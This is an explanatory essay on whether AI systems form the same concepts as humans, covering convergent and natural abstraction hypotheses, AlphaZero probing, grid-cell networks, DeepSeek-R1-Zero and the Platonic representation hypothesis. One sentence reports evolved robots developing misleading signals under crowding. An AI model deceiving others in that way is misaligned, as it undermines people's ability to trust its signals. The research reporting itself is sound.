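Some features of human thought may be much more likely than others to appear in an AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested how to tell which with his *convergent abstraction hypothesis* (2026). An abstraction is a compressed description, such as "apple", that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest. Kulveit expects two learners to arrive at the same abstraction when they learn from similar data, face similar selection pressures, try to do similar things and have a limited range of solutions that work. If any of these conditions changes, they may arrive at different abstractions.

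Kulveit agrees with defenders of convergence that very different learners often end up with the same concepts. But he doesn't infer that such learners will end up with human minds, because a learner could share some conditions with humans and lack others.

### Looking for pressures that extend to AI

In 2023 Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed using convergent evolution to identify pressures that might also act on AI. Anyone who knows how water resists a moving body will expect sharks and dolphins to have similar shapes. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who know nothing about our physics and have only digital models of the animals and some of their evolutionary history. The aliens could probably work out a fair amount about water by noticing which shapes kept recurring. Kulveit and Hadshar think we are in a similar position with minds, since we barely know the "physics" of intelligence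 but can look at what evolution has repeatedly produced.

They start with a feature that several lineages evolved separately and look for the pressure behind it. They then work out what the lineages must already have had for that pressure to produce the feature, and ask whether AI systems have it too. The second step is the hard part. Sharks and dolphins both have backbones, while squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas without one and have quite different bodies. If the aliens had seen only vertebrates, they might well have concluded that every marine hunter looks like a shark.

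Communication is a good test case for the method. People share languages, hormones have similar effects in many parts of the body, and programs exchange messages in fixed formats. In each case the parts coordinate better if a signal means the same thing everywhere. Human languages with many speakers also seem to develop simpler grammars, as a comparison of English with Icelandic suggests, although borrowing from other languages may be part of the reason. Widely used programming languages may not become simpler in the same way, because their designers have to keep old programs working and so can't easily drop old rules.

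Kulveit and Hadshar's own candidates for deep pressures are those that led to multicellular life, agency, intelligence and, much more speculatively, sentience, but they left the details for later work. They also point out that much alignment research already assumes that some property is convergent, often without asking whether AI systems start inside the basin.

### Compression

The most widely shared pressure that Kulveit identifies is the need for compact descriptions. Describing an apple atom by atom takes roughly 10²⁵ numbers, far more than all the world's computers could store. But the atoms mostly move together, so for many purposes a learner can treat the apple as a single solid object described by twelve numbers: three for its position, three for its orientation and six for how fast these are changing. Those are enough to predict quite well where a thrown apple will land. Kulveit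 therefore expects to find something like the concept of an object in animal brains, image networks and even the software that compresses video.

Arithmetic is compression too. Someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't have to learn it again for apples, sheep and coins.

Compression alone doesn't determine which details a learner should keep, though. A commenter raised this problem under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, an outline of a research project by John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. The best way to compress something without losing detail is the same whatever you want it for, but if you have to lose some detail, the best choice of what to keep depends on your purpose. The twelve numbers are all a juggler needs, but they don't include whether the apple is ripe, which matters more to a greengrocer. Almost any learner that deals with apples will need some compact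 description of them, but learners that want different things from apples may well have different descriptions.

### Layers of shared environment

Kulveit divides the environment that learners can share into layers, and uses hypothetical aliens to explain what learners who share each layer would have in common. The first layer is physics. Everything in our universe encounters persistent objects, causes and effects, and conserved quantities such as energy, so he would expect any aliens to discover arithmetic and geometry and to have some idea of objects and causes.

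The next layer is scale. People live among things that measure about a metre, weigh about a kilogram and change over about a second. Aliens who lived at that scale and did similar things would probably also distinguish solids from liquids, and have concepts such as container, path, obstacle and tool. A mind the size of a bacterium might not, because the physical world behaves differently at that scale. For example, water is so thick to a bacterium that it halts almost as soon as it stops swimming, so the concept "throw" would be of little use.

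Kulveit also expects an agent that relies mainly on sonar or smell to form different concepts from one that relies on sight. For instance, an animal's smell lingers after it has gone, so a mind that relied on smell might not separate "here" from "here an hour ago" as sharply as we do.

The last layer is human language and other data that people produce. Aliens who studied it would learn the concepts of apples, chairs, money, smiles and promises. No one would learn from physics alone to treat a banknote differently from other printed paper.

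Applied to three simple learners, the layers lead to quite different predictions:

| Learner | What it shares with people | Concepts it should share | Where it may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text model that learns only from human writing | Language directly; physics, scale and senses only through people's descriptions | Money, promises, chairs, arithmetic | Weight, balance and texture, as things to handle |
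| A household robot that learns from its own cameras and movements, without language | Physics, scale and some senses | Solid object, container, path, obstacle | Money, promises, jokes |
| A program that learns a board game by playing against itself | The rules of the game and the need to compress | Threats, strong positions and other patterns that help to win | Nearly everything outside the game |

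Many robots now run on models that have also learned from text, so actual systems don't divide this neatly. The text model is the oddest of the three because it shares the last layer but doesn't directly share the others. For example, it can learn that lead is heavy only through the writing of people who have lifted it.

Even for the game-playing program, the prediction depends on the game. Replying to Kulveit, one reader guessed that systems trained on chess would share many of their concepts. The reader expected the concepts of systems trained on *Age of Empires*, a strategy game in which players can build a civilisation in many ways, to depend more on what each system happened to learn first. This fits Kulveit's condition that there be few good solutions.

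People can form different concepts even when they share all four layers, if their tools and tasks differ. Another commenter on Wentworth's project described traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it need not exist. The navigators had great trouble understanding the bird's-eye maps that modern sailors use. The same commenter gave an example from American law, which once held that a landowner also owned the space above the land indefinitely far up. After the invention of the aeroplane, the law changed so that landowners couldn't forbid flights. The concept of owning land changed because people wanted something new from it, even though the land was the same.

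Kulveit adds that concepts can depend on a learner's architecture, and cites image networks that can misclassify a picture after tiny changes to it. He also thinks that higher-level concepts probably depend on lower-level ones, much as the shark's shape depends on its backbone.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is more ambitious. It holds that most physical systems have a short summary containing nearly everything that matters far away from them, that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them. His standard example is a gas in a box. Collisions quickly scramble information about where each molecule started, so somebody outside the box needs to know little more than the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. *Natural Abstractions*, a critique of Wentworth's research programme, separates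 the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of them, and either could be right without the other.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, have since proved when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain the same observations with hidden variables of their own. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

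- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither chunk tells you anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either chunk alone, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature meets both, at least approximately. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and someone who knows that reading learns nothing more about one chunk by examining the individual molecules in the other.

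Now suppose Bob uses some other variable, which need only satisfy mediation. That variable accounts for everything the two chunks have in common, including temperature, so anyone who knows it can work out the temperature. The converse also holds. Bob could use the full state of either chunk as his variable, so to guarantee that her variable can be worked out from his, Alice must be able to recover hers from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of these results for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

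This guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two chunks and agree on how to divide what they observe into chunks. Some sets of observations have no natural latent. The guarantee also holds in only one direction, from Bob's variable to Alice's, so his could contain a great deal that she has no concept for. Kulveit accepts that results like these identify an important source of convergence, but says they don't establish which abstractions a given learner will use or how well the agreement will hold up if the learner's design or goals change.

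Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is also common in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among every conceivable meaning. Researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and can sometimes graft parts of one network onto another. Kulveit doesn't dispute that learners agree, but he thinks most of the evidence fits his weaker claim equally well. Babies have human brains, and networks mostly learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. If similar learners in similar conditions form the same concept, that doesn't show that the world itself determines it.

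One reader called this distinction artificial, arguing that wings evolved repeatedly because physical laws limit how an animal can fly, so the convergence can't be separated from those laws. That seems right about wings, and any convergence must have some explanation in the world. But the same laws apply to moles and bats, and moles have no wings because they have no use for them. Explaining wings therefore requires both the laws and the animal's way of life. Similarly, the structure of the world could limit which concepts work well for a given learner without determining which learners will need them.

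Wentworth accepts part of this. In a reply under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, he says that people on an island near the equator would probably never use the concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so no other natural concept is arbitrarily close to "snow". If two minds both have a natural concept of snow, it should be the same concept.

Kulveit and Wentworth therefore disagree mostly about what happens after two learners appear to share a concept. If concepts are discrete, an AI that uses "apple" as we do in ordinary cases probably means the same thing by it. If Kulveit is right, the two concepts could match in almost every case and still diverge once a powerful system starts optimising for its own version. This worries him most for moral concepts. Rival scientific schools describe the same phenomena in different terms, which is some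 evidence against a strong form of discreteness. One commenter on Wentworth's project concluded that few of the many useful abstractions are unique.

### Maps of natural and artificial cognition

In *Evolution of Brains and Computers* (2022), Ricard Solé and Luís Seoane, who study complex systems, describe several constraints that produce similar designs in brains and machines. Brains and computer chips must both pack a lot of wiring into a small space, and both follow Rent's rule, which says that a block of N units has about C = kNᵖ connections to the rest of the system. Here k is the average number of connections per unit, and p is between 0 and 1. If p were 0.75, a block 16 times as large would have only 8 times as many outside connections.

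Solé and Seoane also place organisms and machines on a map with three axes: computational complexity, autonomy, and how much the agents interact. Living things lie along the high-autonomy side, well away from machines, and the gap widens as systems become more complex or interact more. They attribute the gap to natural selection, which favours organisms that keep themselves going, whereas engineers build most machines to perform a task.

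In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) draw three such maps: one for systems without neurons, such as slime moulds, one for animals and artificial agents, and one for people working with AI. All three have large empty regions, which the researchers attribute to the accidents of evolutionary history, physical limits and the limits of current engineering. They say the empty regions on the first map represent forms of cognition that evolution hasn't produced and nobody has built, but that may still be possible. Such regions can fill quickly. On the map of people and AI, the region for rich conversation with a complex machine was largely empty until large language models arrived.

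The gap between animals and machines remains on the 2026 map, where the axis is now agency. Solé and colleagues define agency as |∂J/∂π|, where π is the system's way of choosing actions and J is its expected distance from breakdown over some period. A system has high agency if its survival depends heavily on what it does. An animal that stops looking for food will die, while a program that plays chess badly can start again. Most software therefore scores low however clever it is, so the gap is partly a matter of definition. The maps also have no units. The researchers placed each system by judgement relative to the others, so we can't infer from the size of an empty region how many kinds of mind are missing.

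Experiments with evolving robots fit the conditional view better than the maps do. Solé and Seoane describe robots with lights and simple neural networks that searched for places to recharge and avoided places that drained them. Over generations of selection for better foraging, the robots evolved signals that helped their group, and some evolved misleading signals under crowding. Communication and deception appeared once the machines faced pressures like those on animals, although the experimenters chose both the pressures and the robots' means of signalling.

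Solé and Seoane answer "yes and no" to whether alien minds are possible. They argue that machines need not follow biology, but suspect that minds that have to look after themselves can vary much less. They borrow an argument from the biologist Pere Alberch, who found that even severely malformed embryos fall into recognisable types, although selection never favoured them. The way an embryo grows seems to restrict what can go wrong. The comparison is suggestive, but a neural network doesn't grow from an embryo, so its restrictions would have to come from something else.

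### What would refute it

The claim that convergence depends on conditions could easily end up predicting nothing, because its defenders can attribute any agreement between two learners to similar conditions and any disagreement to some condition that differed. The requirement that there be few good solutions is especially easy to adjust to fit the results, since people may judge how many there were by whether the learners agreed. A fair test would have to specify the conditions and the expected concepts before anyone looked at the results.

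Kulveit would be wrong about what produces convergence if many networks, trained on the same data and task with only their random starting weights varied, regularly formed quite different concepts where his conditions predicted agreement. He would also be wrong if learners with different senses, scales and goals kept forming the same concepts, even under strong optimisation. The layers also imply more specific predictions. For example, a robot shaped like an octopus, with no human data, should acquire "container" long before anything like our "chair", which depends on how people sit.

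Tests on similar learners can't distinguish Kulveit's view from Wentworth's, no matter how often researchers repeat them. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both views give a 90 per cent chance of agreement when conditions match, but that when conditions differ, Kulveit's view gives 30 per cent and Wentworth's still gives 90. Each agreement between dissimilar learners then favours Wentworth's view by 3 to 1, and each disagreement favours Kulveit's by 7 to 1. Researchers would therefore learn the most from learners that have had the least contact with human data.

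## Telling convergence from copying: systems trained without human examples

Researchers have found human-like concepts mostly in networks that learned from human data, which makes the resemblance hard to interpret. An image network might have a concept of snow because any good learner would form one, or because people took its training photographs and chose "snow" as one of the labels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) raises this doubt about much of the earlier evidence. This is a *confound*, meaning that two possible causes, convergence and copying, are both present and we can't tell from the result which one was at work.

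Training a system without human data rules out only one kind of copying, because engineers can also copy brains when they design a network. Systems therefore fall into four kinds, depending on whether they learn from human data and whether their design copies the brain, and the two arguments make different predictions about them.

| | Learned from human data | Learned without human data |
|---|---|---|
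| Brain-inspired architecture | Image networks trained on labelled photographs. The only-model argument predicts resemblance, from both data and design. The convergence argument predicts it too. | Game-playing networks that learn by playing themselves. The only-model argument predicts resemblance only in what the design borrows. The convergence argument predicts human-like concepts if the task has few good solutions. |
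| Other architecture | Language models built on the transformer. The only-model argument predicts resemblance, from the data. The convergence argument predicts it too. | Nearly empty. The only-model argument predicts no resemblance. The convergence argument predicts human-like concepts if the task has few good solutions. |

Both arguments predict resemblance throughout the left-hand column, so finding it there does little to show which is right. The bottom right-hand cell would be the most informative, but it contains very few systems. One candidate is RLGO, an old Go program that *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* mentions as a forerunner of AlphaGo Zero. RLGO judged a position by adding up scores for all the 3 × 3 patterns of stones on the board, and it learned those scores through self-play. It reached only weak amateur level, and even its learning method, temporal-difference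 learning, draws partly on research on animals. Recent versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, are much stronger candidates because they learn from self-play and use transformers, but they only play chess. The cell above contains more systems, but they are nearly as narrow.

### Go without human games

Silver and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Its network takes a board position and gives two outputs: p, a probability for each move, and v, a forecast of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. Before each move, the program uses these outputs to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than p. Once the game has ended with result z, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce

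(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The network therefore gets better at forecasting the winner and at picking good moves without a search. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves still.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

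Go players would recognise much of what AlphaGo Zero learned. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It also found five *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. At 47 hours the corner sequence it played most often was common in professional games, but it later switched to a variation that nobody had known. Human players learn almost at once about ladders, which are chases that can run right across the board, but AlphaGo Zero came to understand them only much later in its training.

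Silver and colleagues also trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in human expert games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Since the game and the architecture were the same, the second network's closer resemblance to human play must have come from the human games. Playing Go extremely well evidently doesn't require playing it quite as people do.

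The phrase "without human knowledge" slightly overstates the program's independence. The designers gave it the rules, a scoring method, an input shaped like the board, and the knowledge that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. They also based its architecture on the best image-recognition networks, which engineers had developed largely by testing them on photographs people had taken.

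### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

Later in 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* introduced AlphaZero, which applies a similar method to chess and shogi as well as Go. McGrath and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, then searched the chess network for human concepts. Their main tool was the *linear probe*, a simple formula used to test whether a concept can be predicted from a network's internal activity.

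Suppose the concept is mobility, a score for how freely a player's pieces can move. The researchers took 100,000 positions from recorded human games and calculated each one's mobility score. They ran the same positions through AlphaZero and recorded the activity z in one layer, a list of 16,384 numbers. They looked for weights w and a constant b that brought w·z + b as close as possible to the mobility score, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. They tested the formula on 30,000 new positions. A weighted sum is too simple to compute much about chess on its own, so if it predicts mobility well, the network has probably already computed most of what the score depends on.

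A probe's score is r², which is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. The researchers also trained probes on the raw board, to see what the network had added, and trained others to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit arbitrary values.

Probes detected many human concepts in the network. The most complex was the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose scoring rules people wrote. After 64,000 of the million training steps, probes could predict this evaluation from the tenth layer onward with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many of the concepts began to appear at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run produced very similar results.

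McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result from how many more pieces of each type one side had. The best-fitting weights ended up close to the values in beginners' books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. The number and value of the pieces began to affect AlphaZero's forecasts before subtler matters such as king safety, and human beginners also learn about piece values first.

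But a successful probe shows only that information about a concept is present in the network. The network might not use it, or might represent something else that usually accompanies the concept. There is also no value of r² above which one can say that a network has a concept. Some concepts, especially ones involving pawns, were hard to find at any stage, though the penalty on weights may have hidden them.

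The probe rated 12 of the positions with the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation too highly for White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead when there are captures to consider, so its evaluation of a single position doesn't need to account for them. AlphaZero's search stops at a fixed depth, so its network has to do some of the looking ahead. The two programs evaluate these positions differently because they search differently, which fits Kulveit's view that a learner's concepts depend partly on how it is built.

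AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also developed differently from that of human players. Almost all recorded games from before 1800 begin with the same move, and players gradually took up others. AlphaZero began by treating all 20 possible first moves alike and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured the spread of first moves in bits, where b bits is equivalent to an even choice among 2ᵇ moves. By that measure, human players went from about 1.3 moves to 3.7 by the end of the twentieth century, while AlphaZero went from 20 to about seven or eight.

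Separate runs of AlphaZero could also come to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, Black can reply by bringing out a knight or by advancing a pawn on the edge of the board. Of four runs that differed only in their random seeds, two gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave roughly the same probability to the pawn move. In theory the two moves are about equally good. Human players had long thought the knight move slightly worse, but it became fashionable when Kramnik championed it at the top level. The training runs therefore led to similar concepts but to different choices where two moves were about equally good, which is roughly what one would expect if convergence depends on there being few good solutions.

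### Concepts missing from human games

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack.

The researchers started with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose and rejected. For a given position, let z⁺ be the network's activity along the chosen line and z⁻ its activity along a rejected one. The researchers looked for a direction d, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that d·z⁺ ≥ d·z⁻ at every step. If AlphaZero chose the line because it had more of something, such as active pieces, d may represent that thing. If it chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. To focus on advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed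 about the best move.

Many of these directions would be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
- *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each direction from the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity on the same number of positions from human games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of what was left.

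Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would get through both filters.

The researchers then taught some of the surviving concepts to four top grandmasters. The players tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, studied AlphaZero's moves in examples, and then tried further positions. All four improved. In one example, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board.

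Four players are too few to show how well such lessons would work in general. Someone who has just studied AlphaZero's moves might also get better at guessing its next one without learning a new concept. The student networks' results are some evidence against this explanation, because lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped them far less than lessons on the relevant concept.

It is less clear how alien the concepts are. The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's activity on two sets of games, so it can find ideas missing from human games, but it can't show whether human players could think of them. The difference between the two sets was also small. In one late layer, positions from human games varied along 7,857 independent directions and positions from AlphaZero's games along 8,269, about 5 per cent more. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions as a rough indication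 of the number of concepts. They also found that the new concepts often combined familiar ones in ways that break the usual principles of good play. They suspect that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain positions, while AlphaZero never picked up those habits. The method may have missed stranger concepts, since it looked only for ones that correspond to a single direction and that another network could learn quickly.

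AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are good evidence that human-like concepts can arise without human examples, alongside concepts that people lack. But people invented Go and chess. The rules of chess define the pieces, the moves and the aim of the game, and they almost directly imply that losing your queen is usually bad. Any strong player will therefore need some way to represent a threat to the queen, whatever the rest of its mind is like. Several runs of AlphaZero also share a design, so they don't count as independent origins in the way that separate animal lineages might. The programs show that chess players converge considerably, which is a much weaker claim than that minds in general converge.

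### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Navigation is a better test in that respect, because space is not a human invention. Mammals have *grid cells*, neurons that each fire at many places in a room. These places form a regular lattice, like the corners of triangular floor tiles. Neuroscientists think grid cells help with *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of where it is by adding up its own movements.

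Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, trained a network to work out a simulated rat's location and heading from its speed and turns as it foraged in a square arena 2.2 metres wide. Of the 512 units in one layer, 129 developed grid-like patterns. The researchers retrained the network 100 times and got a similar proportion each time. When they built the network into a larger system that had to find its way to a goal, the system took shortcuts as soon as they opened up and reached the goal more often than a human expert did.

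This was weaker evidence of convergence than it first seemed, because the researchers had built a good deal of neuroscience into the training. They trained the network to reproduce the activity of two kinds of simulated brain cell, rather than to give its location as a pair of coordinates. *Place cells* each respond to one part of the arena, and the other kind responds to the direction of the head. The researchers had a biological reason for this choice, since both kinds appear in young rats before mature grid cells do, but the network was still learning to imitate a model of part of a rat's brain. The grid-like units also appeared only when the researchers constrained the network during training, for example by randomly switching off half the units in the layer.

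In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested how much such choices matter by training more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network passed if just one of its units had a sufficiently grid-like pattern. The researchers had also concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before.

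The training target mattered most. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grid cells, and neither did networks trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grid cells appeared when each bump was surrounded by a ring of suppressed activity with a particular shape, although real place cells have no such ring. The width the experimenters chose for the bumps determined the spacing of the grid. A rat has several sets of grid cells with distinctly different spacings, but nearly all of these networks developed only one. With a slightly different formula for the ring, one run out of 1,086 produced good grids, and two more runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

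Schaeffer and colleagues also cite earlier critics who found the patterns in Banino's network indistinguishable from smoothed random noise. They conclude that researchers would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells from such networks if neuroscientists had not already discovered them. This is a less obvious form of copying, in which experimenters who know what a brain contains adjust their networks until something similar appears, even if the networks are trained without human data.

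The result also counts against a strong version of the convergence argument, since thousands of networks solved one of the rat's problems without using the rat's solution. A defender could reply that tracking position in an empty square is easy, and that Yamins and Nayebi's theory allows networks to differ on easy tasks. A rat may also need grid cells for something harder. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) found that grid cells in animals likely have a different origin from those in trained networks. Researchers still disagree about what the cells are for, and *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) reviews the theories.

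### Reinforcement learning on top of human text

Language models have a far wider range of abilities than any of these systems, but they start from human writing. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a mixed case. Its developers took a base model trained on text and trained it further by reinforcement learning, without showing it human examples of how to reason through problems. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), simple rules set the rewards by checking whether the answer was correct and whether the model had marked off its reasoning in the required format. The model wrote several answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

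*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The score reached 86.7 per cent when the developers took the most common of many answers. The model also began to check its work and reconsider, using phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider".

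People working on hard problems do this too, and nobody had rewarded the model for it directly. It could be convergence on a useful way of reasoning, or reinforcement learning may only have made an existing habit more common, since the base model had been trained on a great deal of text by people who changed their minds halfway through an argument. We can reasonably infer that reconsidering helps, because it survived a process that rewarded correct answers, but not that a system would have come up with it without human text.

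R1-Zero's reasoning became less human-like in other ways. It was often hard to read, and it switched between languages partway through. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese. Bilingual people also mix languages, but they usually consider whether their listener can follow. R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on whether a reader could follow its reasoning. It was still using human words, though in a new way, so the mixing is weak evidence about how a system trained without any human text would reason.

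DeepSeek then made the reasoning more readable in a model called R1. Its developers began with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. Some of these came from R1-Zero, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that human annotators had corrected them. The developers also added a reward for keeping to one language, which by their account slightly lowered the model's performance. Someone who saw only the finished R1 might think good reasoning naturally comes out orderly and human-sounding, when its developers had trained it to sound that way.

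## Whether artificial networks and brains form the same representations

Researchers can also compare two systems without first choosing concepts to probe for. They give both systems the same items and check whether items with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other.

### Nearest neighbours and brain recordings

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a position in a space with many dimensions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares two networks by their *nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item, it finds the k nearest other items in each network and calculates the fraction of these that the two networks have in common. The score is the average fraction over all items, so it runs from 0 to 1. Comparing the lists entry by entry would be pointless, because they may have different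 lengths and the seventh entry in one has no particular relation to the seventh in the other.

Suppose an image network processes pictures of five things, a language model processes their captions, and k is 1:

| Item | Nearest item in the image network | Nearest item in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Tennis ball | Pear | No |
| Pear | Apple | Apple | Yes |
| Tennis ball | Apple | Dog | No |
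| Dog | Wolf | Wolf | Yes |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |

Three of the five match, so the score is 0.6. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items. Here that average is 1/4. The score of 0.6 is higher, but with so few items it could easily be luck, since 22 of the 120 ways to pair the five pictures with the five captions (18 per cent) give 0.6 or more.

To compare a network with a brain, researchers record an animal's neurons while it looks at pictures, then run the same pictures through the network. They predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the network's activity, much as linear probes were used to find chess concepts in AlphaZero. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used recordings for 2,560 images, including some from 168 electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex,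 a late stage of the visual system that helps to recognise objects. They fitted the weights on 90 per cent of the images and tested the predictions on the rest. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation possible for that data.

A high score on this test shows that the network contains enough information to predict the neurons' responses. But the weighted sum can ignore any parts of the network that don't help with the prediction, so a network could predict every recorded neuron and still have many features that no brain has.

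Similarity can also come from the way engineers wire networks, before any training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. Among trained models, the similarity was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer, and it was highest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Two systems can evidently represent a question similarly and then process it differently.

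### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues' Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their training task or whether they learn from images or text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough learner would infer the reality that produces them.

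"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision networks with different architectures and training, and found that the ones that did well on more of 19 image tasks had more similar representations. It then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both networks. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with the vision networks. Language models with more neighbours in common also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

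Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the names of colours much as people perceive the colours, with similar shades close together. Huh and colleagues reproduced this finding and got roughly the same arrangement from how often colours appear near each other in photographs. However, the language models had learned from text written by people who could see the colours.

Their mathematical argument uses an imaginary world made up of separate events. The learners in this world are trained to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. Huh and colleagues show that such a learner will make the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

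log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose snow appears in one scene in 100, sledges in one in 100, and both in one in 200. Chance alone would put them together in one scene in 10,000, so the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event corresponds to exactly one picture and exactly one description, these frequencies are the same for pictures and for descriptions. A learner that has only pictures and a learner that has only text will therefore end up with the same similarities.

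Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why real networks might converge too. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the idea behind Yamins and Nayebi's theorems. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions, and there are fewer simple solutions than complicated ones.

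Huh and colleagues acknowledge several limits to this convergence. Pictures and descriptions do not correspond one to one. No caption fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Robotics does not yet show the same convergence, and specialised systems may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality as a whole. They also note that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning, so models might come to have human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. This rival explanation for their findings is close to the design version of the only-model argument.

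The scores were also low. The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Some of the overlap could also come from copying people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions.

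### What survived recalibration

Maria Brbić, of the Swiss university EPFL, asks in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) why a measure should find any similarity between two random models that have never been trained. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, identifies two ways larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

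Wider layers and greater depth can both make larger networks look more alike than they are. Width affects measures that compare all the similarities between items at once, the most common of which is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If two unrelated networks each use d numbers to describe each of n items, their CKA score is above zero and grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Larger models tend to have wider layers, which raises this baseline. Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks give 2,304, so the deeper networks have many more chances of a high score by luck.

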